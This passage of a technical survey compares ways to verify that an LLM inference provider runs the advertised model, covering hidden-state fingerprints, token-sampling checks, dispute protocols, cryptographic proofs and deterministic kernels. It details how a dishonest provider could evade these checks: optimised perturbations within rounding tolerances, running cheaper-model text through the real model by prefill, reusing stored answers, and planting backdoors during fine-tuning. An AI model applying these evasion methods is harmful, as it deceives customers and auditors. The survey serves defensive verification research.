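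| Tolerance | Qwen3-8B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case bound | 12.6% | 58.6% | 0% |

The paper's summary reports a 2.4% attack success rate when a verifier relies only on theoretical bounds. That figure is for the probabilistic bound, and the worst-case bound allowed far more manipulation. The measured thresholds stopped every attack, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold.

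The 0% for Qwen3-8B still needs some qualification, because the attack chose its target tokens at random from across the vocabulary. Even in the closest group, the target's logit was on average about 18 below that of the model's first choice. The attack narrowed this gap by about 0.8 under the measured thresholds and by about 2 under the loosened ones. Gaps that small between the two most likely tokens are not unusual, so a provider willing to accept the second choice could probably have switched tokens at some positions. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-break rule in advance for cases where a tolerated difference could change which token is chosen.

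### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

Separate limits for each operator also make it possible to settle a dispute without asking a judge to rerun the whole model. The model's owner first publishes cryptographic commitments to the weights, the sequence of operators and the thresholds. After each request, the provider commits to the input and output. The result becomes final after a waiting period unless a challenger reruns the model and finds a difference above the threshold. The dispute then proceeds as follows:

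1. The provider divides the sequence of operators into a number of consecutive slices and commits to the values that pass between them.
2. The challenger recomputes the slices and names the first one whose output exceeds its thresholds. In doing so, the challenger accepts all earlier slices, and therefore the inputs to the disputed one.
3. The provider divides the disputed slice again, and the process repeats until only one operator is left.

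With two slices per round, the number of operators in dispute halves each round, so 4,096 operators take 12 rounds. The test models took 11 to 13 rounds. With 12 slices per round, BERT-large took about three. During a dispute, the challenger did 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computation as a single pass through the model.

Both sides now agree on the inputs to the last operator and dispute only its output. If the output lies outside the calculated bound, the provider loses, and this verdict doesn't require trusting anyone's hardware or honesty. The bound is loose, but it settles the clearest cases, such as a different model. If the output lies within the bound, a committee reruns the operator and votes using the tighter, measured thresholds. This test requires an honest majority on the committee.

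The loser forfeits a deposit. According to Yao and colleagues' formula, this penalty must exceed the saving from cheating divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If cheating saves $1 per request and checks catch 5% of it with no false alarms, the penalty must exceed $20. If the test also flagged 1% of honest requests, the penalty would have to exceed $25, and an honest provider would lose at least 25 cents per request on average, which can make such a market unattractive.

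New chips and software may produce differences outside the published limits, so each addition requires recalibration. All the tests used fp32, but providers of large language models commonly use bf16 or lower precision.

### Whether bf16 is precise enough

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, conclude that bf16 is too coarse for safe checks of inference. Their system, AFTUNE, is for customers of proprietary models, who can't recompute an answer themselves. The provider runs the model on GPUs, stores the hidden states at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and sends the customer hashes of these states. The customer later chooses a block to check, and a trusted execution environment at the provider's site recomputes it. This environment is a protected part of a CPU that even the provider can't tamper with.

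The hashes must match exactly, but the recomputed output y′ may differ slightly from the stored output y, as long as the relative error

|y′ − y| / |y|

stays below a threshold. Jin and colleagues measured this error for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and two vision models, with an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 as the provider's GPU and an Intel Xeon as the CPU. In fp32 it was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than in bf16. As expected, larger blocks produced larger errors.

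The researchers then looked for the smallest changes to the hidden states that would alter the model's prediction. They used an optimisation similar to the attack on TAO and let it change the hidden states at every block boundary. Unlike the TAO tests, one version of the attack counted any change of prediction as a success, including a switch to the runner-up. In many configurations, the changes were within or close to the normal range of bf16 errors. In those configurations, a threshold loose enough to accept honest runs would also accept the attack. In fp32, even the smallest successful change was orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend fp32 as the minimum precision for checking inference.

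Using fp32 would double the size of the weights and probably cut generation speed by about half. Jin and colleagues also point out that the attack on bf16 is difficult in practice, because the provider would have to solve an optimisation problem for each answer while the customer waits. They don't rely on this difficulty for security.

Their conclusion is compatible with the success of whole-model fingerprints in bf16, which detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens, because the providers in these tests behave very differently. Quantization changes almost every activation of every token, and the provider doesn't control the direction of the changes. An optimised attack uses only the changes that affect the prediction most, so its changes can be far smaller. It can also target a single token in a long answer, and averaging the score over 1,000 tokens then divides the attack's effect by 1,000.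 Quantization also saves the provider money, while the attack requires a run of the correct model and a lot of extra computation.

A bf16 tolerance thus seems tight enough to catch a provider that cuts costs, but too wide to stop one willing to pay to change a particular answer. Jin and colleagues' results for fine-tuning, which AFTUNE also checks, fit this distinction. To plant a backdoor in the weights, an attacker had to change them by orders of magnitude more than the normal recomputation error, even in bf16. The hardware may also explain part of the difficulty with inference, because AFTUNE compares a GPU with a CPU, while the fingerprint tests compared GPUs with each other.

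### Which runs count as honest

A measured tolerance depends on which runs the verifier accepts as correct, a problem Karvonen and colleagues faced with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives their Token-DiFR results for this model, with a verifier that always used vLLM on one H200.

| Provider's setup | Tokens matching the verifier's | Mean score | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
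| vLLM, four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| vLLM, four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| vLLM, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Hugging Face, one H200 | 95% | 0.06 | 5.24 |
| vLLM, one H200, FP8 KV cache | 96% | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| vLLM, one H200, 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 3.07 |

The run with the Hugging Face library used the right weights in the right format, but Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from their main baseline because it deviated about as much as an FP8 cache. By these figures it deviated more than the FP8 run, and its mean score was slightly higher than that of the 4-bit model. They kept the run on a single A100 in the baseline, although its mean score equalled that of the FP8 run and its rare deviations were larger. Excluding one run and keeping the other was therefore partly a matter of judgement.

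When Karvonen and colleagues added the Hugging Face run to the baseline, an FP8 cache became difficult to detect in this model. They report results with and without that run, and 4-bit weights were easy to detect in both. Clipping makes this possible despite the mean scores, because it gives more weight to how often tokens differ, and tokens differed more often with 4-bit weights.

The evidence on whether the Hugging Face deviation was harmless is mixed. On average, the reference model assigned the tokens from this run as high a probability as its own, and assigned a lower probability to those of the 4-bit model. That suggests the run was different but not worse. However, the same library caused no unusual deviation with Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B. The Hugging Face run also contains almost 30% more tokens than the reference run, and rounding is unlikely to explain this if both runs used the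 same prompts. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the mixture-of-experts design or a software detail.

Pooling many honest setups can make faults harder to detect, and extra tokens don't always fix this. Averaging reduces random variation from token to token, but a setup's persistent offset stays the same however many tokens the verifier collects. If one honest GPU has a mean score of 0.02, the threshold must be above 0.02 even for a million tokens, and any fault with a lower mean will pass. This probably explains a result from Karvonen and colleagues, who raised the sampling temperature of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 1.0 to 1.1. Token-DiFR detected the change within a few thousand tokens with a baseline from the H200 alone, but did no better than chance after 10,000 with the pooled vLLM baseline.

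A pooled threshold also allows larger faults from some providers than from others. A provider that uses the same hardware and software as the verifier produces almost no noise, so it could introduce a considerable fault before its score reached that of an honest provider with an A100. Separate baselines for each setup would fix this, but the verifier would have to know which setup the provider uses. Otherwise, a provider could claim to use the noisiest permitted hardware to get the widest tolerance. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the verifier could test such a claim, because numerical deviations can reveal the serving program, attention kernel and GPU from the answers alone.

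Guo and colleagues compare each run with an ideal calculation in full precision, so they don't have to choose a reference GPU. The ideal run uses the provider's choices of tokens and experts, so the two runs can't diverge at a near-tie. It also adds no rounding noise. If the errors of two bf16 runs are independent and equally large, the runs differ from each other by √2 times as much as each differs from the exact result. The verifier still has to decide how far an honest run may be from the ideal one.

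Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler calibration for everyday use. The verifier makes a known change to one reference setup, such as using an FP8 cache, and accepts any deviation no larger than the one this change causes. This makes the tolerance an explicit choice, but a verifier who calibrates with an FP8 cache must then accept its use.

In November 2025 they used similar reference points to audit five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero. Groq's score lay between those of the bf16 model and the model with an FP8 cache. SiliconFlow's was close to that of an fp8 model, which is what the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their deviation. The score alone can't distinguish a different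 template from a compressed model.

Making every program deterministic wouldn't settle what counts as the same model either. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each give repeatable results that still differ from one another. An exact comparison like the one Cankaya proposes needs no tolerance, but the verifier must know which software the provider used.

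Karvonen and colleagues let the end user decide whether a difference between implementations is acceptable. In TAO, the model's owner publishes the thresholds with the commitments to the weights. When *One Token Is Enough* tests how well its fingerprints carry over between serving systems, it counts the same model at different providers as genuine. These choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same run, so a promise to serve "Qwen3-30B-A3B in bf16" is too vague to test at this level of detail. The parties would also have to agree on the reference software, the permitted hardware and the largest deviation they will accept.

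## What a matching fingerprint proves

Suppose a provider and a verifier have agreed on a reference setup and a tolerance, and the provider's fingerprint falls within it. Concluding that the advertised model wrote the answer takes two steps:

1. The fingerprint matches, so the advertised model computed these hidden states from this text.
2. The advertised model computed these hidden states from this text, so it wrote the text.

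A matching fingerprint is fairly strong evidence that someone ran the advertised model, or one close to it, on the text. Unrelated models almost never produce matching fingerprints, and a provider has no obvious way to find the right hidden states for a new text without running such a model. How close the model must be depends on the tolerance. A match doesn't show when the computation took place or on whose machine, but most customers won't care.

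The second step fails because a model can produce the right hidden states for a text it did not generate. The verifier's own replay does this by feeding a finished text into the model. A provider can do the same with an answer from a smaller model, a page from a book or an answer with an advertisement inserted. An odd text may have unusual hidden states, but they will match because the verifier compares them with a replay of the same text.

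A matching fingerprint proves that running the text through the model produces these hidden states, but not that the model's sampling procedure chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues make this objection to all fingerprints of internal states, including their own Activation-DiFR.

### Speculative decoding

Honest providers also run one model's text through another when they use speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, often by a factor of two to three. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model, which the customer is paying for, processes them all in one pass, much as in prefill. The provider then accepts or rejects each proposed token.

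In the standard version, let p(x) be the probability the draft model gives token x, and q(x) the probability the target model gives it. The provider accepts a proposed token x with probability q(x)/p(x), or always if q(x) is larger than p(x). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to q(x) − p(x), counting negative values as zero.

Suppose only tokens A and B are possible. The draft model gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, while the target model gives each 50%. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time, and the provider accepts it with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, so the customer receives A 50% of the time. The draft model proposes B the other 20% of the time, and the provider always accepts it. In the remaining 30% of cases, the provider rejects A and replaces it with B, which brings B to 50% as well. The customer therefore receives tokens with exactly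 the target model's probabilities, although the draft model proposed most of them.

A provider that skips this test and accepts every proposal returns A 80% of the time. The fingerprints still match because the target model processed the same tokens that the customer receives. The acceptance test comes after the last hidden state, so a fingerprint can't show whether the provider ran the test.

The customer therefore needs to know whether the agreed sampling rule, applied to the target model's probabilities, would have produced these tokens, rather than simply who wrote the text. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) considers a provider that generates text with a cheap model and then runs it through the target model. Song counts this as legitimate speculative decoding if every token complies with the sampling rule.

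### What a matching fingerprint costs the provider

Karvonen and colleagues have a partial answer to the problem. Running the model makes up the vast majority of the cost of inference, so it is also where a provider could save the most by cheating. A provider that generates text with a cheaper model must still run the correct one to obtain valid fingerprints, and they say this uses the same computing power and memory that the provider wanted to save.

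This claim is right about memory, since the provider has to load the full weights and needs enough memory for both models. It is also roughly right about the amount of arithmetic. But it overstates the GPU time, because the provider already has the finished text and can process it with prefill, which has 3 to 5 times the throughput of decode by the same paper's figures.

Let the cost of decoding one token with the correct model be 1. Obtaining its hidden states by prefill then costs between 0.2 and 0.33. If a much smaller model can write the text for 0.1 per token, the total is 0.3 to 0.43, and the provider saves 57–70% while every fingerprint matches. If the cheaper model is a compressed copy that costs 0.7 per token, the total is 0.9 to 1.03 and cheating saves almost nothing. (The costs of the cheaper models are only illustrative.)

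The saving is smaller compared with honest speculative decoding. A speedup of two to three times corresponds to about 0.33 to 0.5 of ordinary decoding's GPU time per token, not much more than the cheat's 0.3 to 0.43. A provider that already runs a draft model would gain little by keeping draft tokens that the target model rejects. On a busy server, however, speculative decoding may save less GPU time than its speedup suggests, in which case cheating would save more.

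A tighter tolerance wouldn't help catch a provider that computes its fingerprints by prefill. The verifier also uses prefill, so these fingerprints should match at least as closely as those from honest decoding.

Song's list of ways to save money includes returning a stored answer to a request that resembles an earlier one. If the two prompts are identical, the stored fingerprint also matches, so the provider doesn't have to run the correct model for the new request. A customer who asks the same question 20 times to see how much the answers vary could receive one answer 20 times, each with a valid fingerprint.

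### Checking the choice of tokens

Token-DiFR tests how the provider samples tokens, which fingerprints do not cover. The provider and the verifier share the sampling seed, so the verifier can work out which token the provider should have chosen.

Most serving programs, including vLLM, sample with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to Gumbel noise, g(i) = −ln(−ln u). It multiplies the noise by the temperature T, adds it to the token's logit ℓ(i), and picks the token with the highest total:

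ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

This selects each token with exactly the probability that the logits give it at temperature T. Once the seed is fixed, the noise is fixed too, and the choice is no longer random. Here is an invented example for the text "My favourite colour is", with T = 1:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2.0 | 53% | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| blue | 1.6 | 35% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
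| green | 0.5 | 12% | −0.4 | 0.1 |

A verifier needs the seed to tell that only "blue" is correct. Without it, the verifier would have no reason to reject any of these tokens, since even "green" appears 12% of the time.

Numerical noise can change the logits slightly, so the verifier doesn't insist on an exact match. Let v be the verifier's token and c the one that the provider claims. The score is the gap between their totals:

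gap = (ℓ(v) + T × g(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T × g(c))

If the provider returns "blue", the gap is 0. If it returns "red", the gap is 2.8 − 2.3 = 0.5. If the noise for "blue" had been 0.71 instead of 1.2, its total would have been 2.31, and returning "red" would have produced a gap of only 0.01, which rounding can easily explain. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly on one A100, one token in 100 had a gap above 0.61. A single gap of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove cheating, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

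Some samplers exclude unlikely tokens. If the provider returns a token that the verifier's filter has removed, the gap is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum. At temperature zero, the noise disappears from the formula, so the verifier needs no seed and just checks whether the provider chose the top-scoring token.

### How much evidence the tokens give

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B reached 99% in every honest setup, but two of the Qwen3-30B-A3B setups in the earlier table reached only 97% and 95%. Where the tokens differ, there are typically only two or three plausible candidates.

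Even with the wrong seed, 76% of tokens match for Llama 3.1 8B, 79% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. At most positions one token is so likely that the seed rarely affects the choice, so nearly all the evidence comes from the remaining positions. Even so, 100 tokens were enough to recognise a wrong seed almost perfectly for Qwen3-30B-A3B (AUC at 1% FPR of 0.998).

Of the faults tested, using the wrong seed is the most similar to using text generated elsewhere, because the correct model is running but the tokens weren't sampled with the agreed random numbers. Text from a smaller model should be at least as easy to recognise, since it would also contain tokens to which the correct model assigns a low probability. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this case directly.

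Compressed copies of the correct model are harder to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights, AUC rose above 0.999 at 300 tokens. The stricter AUC at 1% FPR was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000. Detecting an FP8 KV cache took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens in the two 8B models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B with this cache, the stricter score was 0.93 at 3,000 tokens and reached 1.000 at 10,000. Often, more than 95% of a slightly faulty model's tokens match those the correct model would have chosen, and Karvonen and colleagues consider identical text effectively legitimate.

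A simpler test uses cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the provider's tokens are on average under the verifier's model. It needs no seed, but it takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect quantization. It is also easier to fool, because many texts have the same average probability but very few follow from a given seed. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the correct model's, the cross-entropy test did barely better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

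*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes another check that uses probabilities, designed for networks of independently owned GPUs. The provider sends compressed log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's token probabilities), and the verifier recomputes 10 single tokens and applies statistical tests. The data take up 250–313 kilobytes per 10,000 tokens, three to four times as much as TOPLOC's fingerprints. Singh considers the method resistant to providers that substitute a cheaper model during decoding. Karvonen and colleagues object that, like the fingerprints, it can't verify sampling. They seem right about the log-probabilities themselves, because a provider can compute correct ones for any text by prefill. But statistical tests may still expose a text whose tokens don't fit those probabilities.

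### What Token-DiFR needs from the provider

Token-DiFR sends no extra data, but the verifier must know the provider's sampling code, and the provider must accept a seed with each request. The provider shouldn't choose the seed, because it could then generate several answers with different seeds and return the one it prefers. Having the customer choose the seed also prevents the provider from reusing stored answers, since a new seed requires a new text.

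A customer can test a provider at temperature zero without fingerprinting hidden states. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others.

Speculative decoding complicates the check because it uses random numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues outline a solution in which the provider records whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement for a rejected one, or the extra token that the target model adds when no proposal is rejected. The verifier then runs the draft and target models on the finished text and tests each token under the rule for its type. They haven't tested this procedure, and other versions of speculative decoding would need their own rules.

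For critical applications, the DiFR paper recommends combining Token-DiFR with Activation-DiFR. Together they check both the computation and the choice of tokens, but their sensitivity depends on how the provider cheats. If the fingerprints come from a 4-bit model, Activation-DiFR detects the 4-bit weights within a few tokens. If the provider generates the text with the 4-bit model but computes the fingerprints with the original, the fingerprints match however many tokens the verifier checks. Only Token-DiFR can then detect the substitution, and it needs several hundred tokens. Many answers are shorter than that, so the verifier would often be judging the provider's service as a whole rather than a particular answer.

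### Whether one layer is enough

Baser and colleagues instead object to the first step of the argument, because they consider the last layer too little evidence that the model computed everything correctly.

In the TensorCommitments scheme, the provider sends a short cryptographic value that commits it to the hidden states of every layer. The verifier then chooses some layers and asks for individual activations and the numbers from which the model computed them. It checks that these belong to the committed hidden states and repeats the small calculations using the model's weights, which doesn't require a GPU. The verifier favours layers that seem to affect the output most, but chooses partly at random so that the provider can't predict which layers it can safely alter.

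This scheme detected about 96% of the attacks in the earlier comparison with TOPLOC. Its advantage reached 48% for one type of attack. It takes the provider roughly 1% of the inference time and the verifier 0.12%. On newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families, it detected between 95% and 96% of attacks. The earlier reservations about this comparison still apply, and the method can detect faults only in the entries that the verifier samples.

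Ong and colleagues address a related worry about TOPLOC, that a smaller or pruned model might imitate a large model's last hidden states. They argue that this would be very difficult, and that a small model able to do it would have to be about as capable as the large one. Their argument is convincing when the whole model is replaced, because the output head computes the logits directly from the last hidden state. A model that reproduced this state exactly would therefore give the same answers. The last hidden states also depend on earlier layers through the KV cache. Altering a middle layer changes the keys and values that later tokens use, so their last hidden states can reveal the change.

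This argument is weaker when only one answer is changed slightly. The last hidden states can differ enough to change a token and still be within TOPLOC's tolerance. Checking other layers may well provide useful evidence in such cases.

Checking more layers doesn't help establish who wrote the text, however, because if a provider runs someone else's text through the correct model, the hidden states are correct at every layer. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their commitment checks don't establish provenance.

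### Who can carry out a replay

A verifier needs the model's weights, the complete text the model processed and, for Token-DiFR, the sampling seed. Song points out that a customer of a closed model has none of these. The weights are secret, and the text often includes a system prompt and reasoning steps that the provider doesn't show. Even someone who obtained the weights couldn't replay an answer without this undisclosed text, because every later hidden state depends on it.

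A company can still use replay to monitor its own closed model, but this gives customers no independent evidence. The kind of trusted hardware AFTUNE uses lets customers check a closed model, but Song objects that they then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

Replay can also reveal confidential information. Baser and colleagues criticise TOPLOC for exposing internal states and thereby violating users' privacy. An outside verifier gets to read the whole conversation. This isn't a problem when customers check their own answers with public weights, since they already have the text and can compute every hidden state themselves. If the weights are secret, each fingerprint also reveals a little information about the model, so a company may be unwilling to publish fingerprints for millions of answers.

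### What cryptographic proofs add

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check an answer without a GPU or a copy of the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it then proves that the committed weights produce that answer when applied to the customer's prompt. A provider has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. The proof can also cover the choice of tokens by including the sampling rule. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

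Proof systems usually work with exact integers, so their developers first convert the model into an integer version with fixed rounding rules. The proof then applies to this version, not to the original bf16 model.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work by having the provider prove only part of the computation. They divide Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks, and the provider commits to the values that pass between them before the verifier learns which chunks the provider must prove. The provider always proves the first and last chunks, to tie the proof to the prompt and the answer.

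Their single run of this model took about 13.9 hours. Inference with the integer model took 13.5 of those hours, and committing to the values and proving five chunks took 21 minutes. Verification took 46 seconds on a CPU without the weights. Preparing the model took another 5.4 hours, but a provider has to do this only once. The run had room for at most eight tokens of text, so the time per token is far too long for ordinary use.

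Proving five chunks also gives little assurance about one answer. Three of the five were chosen at random from 161, so a single faulty chunk has a 1.9% chance of being among those three. An auditor would need 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of finding that fault. The method doesn't hide information about the weights. Lim and Yong didn't measure how closely the integer version of Llama 2 70B follows the original, but for the much smaller TinyLlama, the integer and original versions agreed on the most likely token at about 85% of positions.

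The proof in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers the entire reply, including every sampled token and the decision to stop. The sampling seed depends on a number that the customer supplies, so the provider can't freely choose the seed. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and would cost about 6.4 cents at public prices. Verification took 19 seconds on one CPU core.

Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they verify. They take up 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, compared with 33 kilobytes for TOPLOC fingerprints of the same text. Someone who has the weights and a GPU can replay the inference with far less computation.

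The customer also has to accept the integer model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer and bf16 versions agree on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions, so a provider can't expect to prove a long answer generated in bf16. The integer model may not be much worse. Solberg found that integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the bf16 versions on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

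The proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system is suitable only for open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights. But by default, each proof checks only the most likely next token after a 1,024-token text, and FlashProve doesn't check sampling. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary prefill.

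Song designed *FlashProve-Next* for closed models that run in their normal floating-point formats. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule, serves the answer as usual, and later proves random samples of the computation. Each operation has its own rounding tolerance, as in TAO, so the model doesn't need an integer version. In tests on five models, all of the about 3.8 million blocks and rows from honest runs stayed within these tolerances.

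The largest model with a complete proof timing is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with about one-fiftieth as many weights as Solberg's test model. The proof took 450 seconds of GPU time. The mathematical argument that this fast version hides the weights is still incomplete.

By default, a provider passes if less than half of the computational work is faulty and less than half of the tokens violate the sampling rule. The token limit seems too loose to rule out text from elsewhere. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, only 15–24% of tokens were wrong when the provider used the wrong seed, and 7–8% when it used 4-bit weights. If these shares are similar under Song's sampling rule, a provider could generate the text with a 4-bit copy, run it through the original model and obtain a valid proof. Lowering both limits to 10% would catch the wrong seed but probably not the 4-bit copy, and each proof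 would require about 6.6 times as much computation.

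## Exact matching, and rounding errors that identify the hardware

Any tolerance leaves a provider some room to deviate, and someone has to decide how much. A verifier that can reproduce the provider's hidden states to the last bit needs no tolerance. The provider can then send an ordinary SHA-256 hash, which takes 32 bytes however long the answer is, and the verifier checks that its own hash matches. This is feasible because GPUs usually repeat their results exactly under fixed conditions. The provider can either use software whose results don't depend on the conditions, or record the conditions so that the verifier can recreate them.

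### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch size is the condition that changes most often on a busy server. The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines keep the order of additions the same for each request, no matter how many other requests the GPU is processing. Only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention need new kernels, because the other operations contain no long sums.

In normalization, one core always adds up a whole row, even if the batch is so small that other cores sit idle. In matrix multiplication, the kernel uses the same tile size and the same tensor-core instruction for every batch and never splits a sum between cores. This made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library, and the slowdown was larger for very small batches.

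Attention is harder because the kernel has to split the sum over earlier tokens to keep many cores busy on a single request with a long text. Ordinary kernels set the number of pieces first and then divide the tokens evenly. They might split 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250, but a fuller batch may need only two pieces of 500, which changes the order of additions. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. It also writes new keys and values into the cache before it starts, so the boundaries stay the same whether a token arrives alone or with the rest of the text.

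This helps a verifier because decode and prefill then add numbers in the same order, so a fast prefill replay should reproduce the provider's hidden states exactly. A reinforcement learning experiment provides supporting evidence. The training program recomputed the token probabilities of answers that the serving program had generated, and the measured divergence between the two sets of probabilities stayed at zero throughout. The experiment compared only output probabilities, but these are unlikely to have agreed so consistently if the hidden states had differed.

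Cankaya reports that batch invariance reduces throughput by about 20%, but that figure applies only to matrix multiplication. The slowdown for a whole server was larger. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B, while the first deterministic version took 55 and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the kernels, and later ones may be much faster. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims in its April 2026 technical report on its V4 models that a full set of batch-invariant kernels adds minimal overhead, and negligible overhead in decode. If other providers can achieve the same, batch size will no longer be much of an obstacle to exact checks, though the chip and the software version will still affect the result.

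### Checking tokens and rolling back

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that the batch-invariant mode of the serving program SGLang still reduces throughput by 24–36%. The mode slows every request in the batch, even when only one needs reproducible output. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of them required reproducible output, the total fell to 415.

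LLM-42 avoids most of this overhead because rounding rarely changes the next token. The server generates tokens with its ordinary kernels, then runs them through the same model again. This second pass always processes the same number of tokens, so its order of additions doesn't change.

Suppose the server has confirmed token A and then generated B, C and D. The fixed-shape pass calculates which token should follow each of these. If it confirms B but selects X instead of C, the server keeps B and X, discards C and D, and continues from X. The server also replaces the keys and values from the ordinary run with those from the fixed-shape pass, because rounding errors in the cache could change later tokens. Users see only confirmed tokens.

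Checking more tokens at once uses the GPU more efficiently, but each mismatch wastes more work. The server had to regenerate 6.81% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.41% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches of several requests together. When all requests required reproducible output, it regenerated 10.97% of tokens in one of eight workloads and less than 2.5% in the other seven. In the test with one such request among 11, it produced 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than the ordinary mode.

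Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to produce identical text, but the hidden states from the ordinary kernels still vary from run to run. A provider that wanted to publish hashes would therefore have to hash the hidden states from the fixed-shape pass, which a verifier with the same type of GPU and the same software could repeat.

### Fixing the machine or the arithmetic

The simplest way to deal with differences between chips is to allow only one type. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference service in which everyone who runs or checks a model uses the same GPU type, driver and software package. Its kernels add numbers in a fixed order without atomic additions, and reach 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's library. The provider publishes the encrypted request and answer with a signed receipt that contains their hashes. As in TAO, anyone can challenge the result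 during a waiting period. A committee then reruns the request, and the provider loses its deposit unless two thirds of the committee get exactly the same bytes.

Alves and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines, and every hash matched in 10,000 runs. The hashes covered the prompt, logits and tokens, but not the hidden states. No hash matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 10^−7.

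Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing, until Alves and colleagues switched on the GPUs' error correction. Even an exact check can therefore produce a false alarm, and an honest provider with a defective GPU could lose its deposit.

ReproFuse, a set of kernels from Cooper and colleagues in September 2026, performs the same additions in the same order on every chip. It uses the GPU's general-purpose cores, which follow the standard rounding rules, instead of its tensor cores, whose internal arithmetic varies between chips. The GPU reads the weights in bf16, converts them to fp32 and adds the products in an order that depends only on the shape of the matrices. In all seven test cases, an A100, an L40S and an H100 returned identical bits. LayerCast, an earlier method that also computes in fp32 but uses NVIDIA's library, did not give the same result on all three chips in any of the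 seven cases.

ReproFuse doesn't cover attention, so attention still causes differences between chips. Cooper and colleagues compared the gap between the logits of the two most likely tokens. The gap was bitwise identical on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4% of positions, but at only 9.6% in comparisons with the H100. The generated text was almost always the same, and across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the chips gave different answers to only one problem. That is good enough for reproducible text, but a hash of the hidden states from another chip would usually fail to match on the H100, because identical hidden states would have produced identical gaps.

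Avoiding tensor cores also slows inference. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, which is much slower than ordinary bf16 inference. For most layers, ReproFuse was faster on an L40S than on an H100, because the H100's main advantage is its tensor cores, which ReproFuse doesn't use.

Integer arithmetic removes the problem because integers have the same sum in any order, as long as the total doesn't overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) presents tritify, a program that converts a model's weights to integers of about 19 bits, converts its activations to integers, and looks up functions such as the exponential in tables. The logits of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had the same SHA-256 hash on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD server processor.

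In a larger test, three machines together ran GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 107 billion weights. After each of the 46 layers, the hidden states had the same hash as those from a single machine. This is direct evidence that hashing hidden states can work for a large model, at least when all the machines are honest. But generating the seven tokens of "The capital of France is Paris." took over 10 minutes.

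The integer model also differs slightly from the original. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two had the same most likely token at 509 of 512 positions (99.4%). This is much higher than the 86% Solberg reported for an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, but it comes from one short test of a far smaller model.

Integer arithmetic doesn't make the result independent of batching either. The program scales activations by the largest value in the group of tokens it is processing, so the same token's activations can become different integers in prefill and decode. Karim therefore promises identical results only for the same schedule, and leaves a protocol against dishonest providers to future work.

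### How Hawkeye recovers a tensor core's arithmetic

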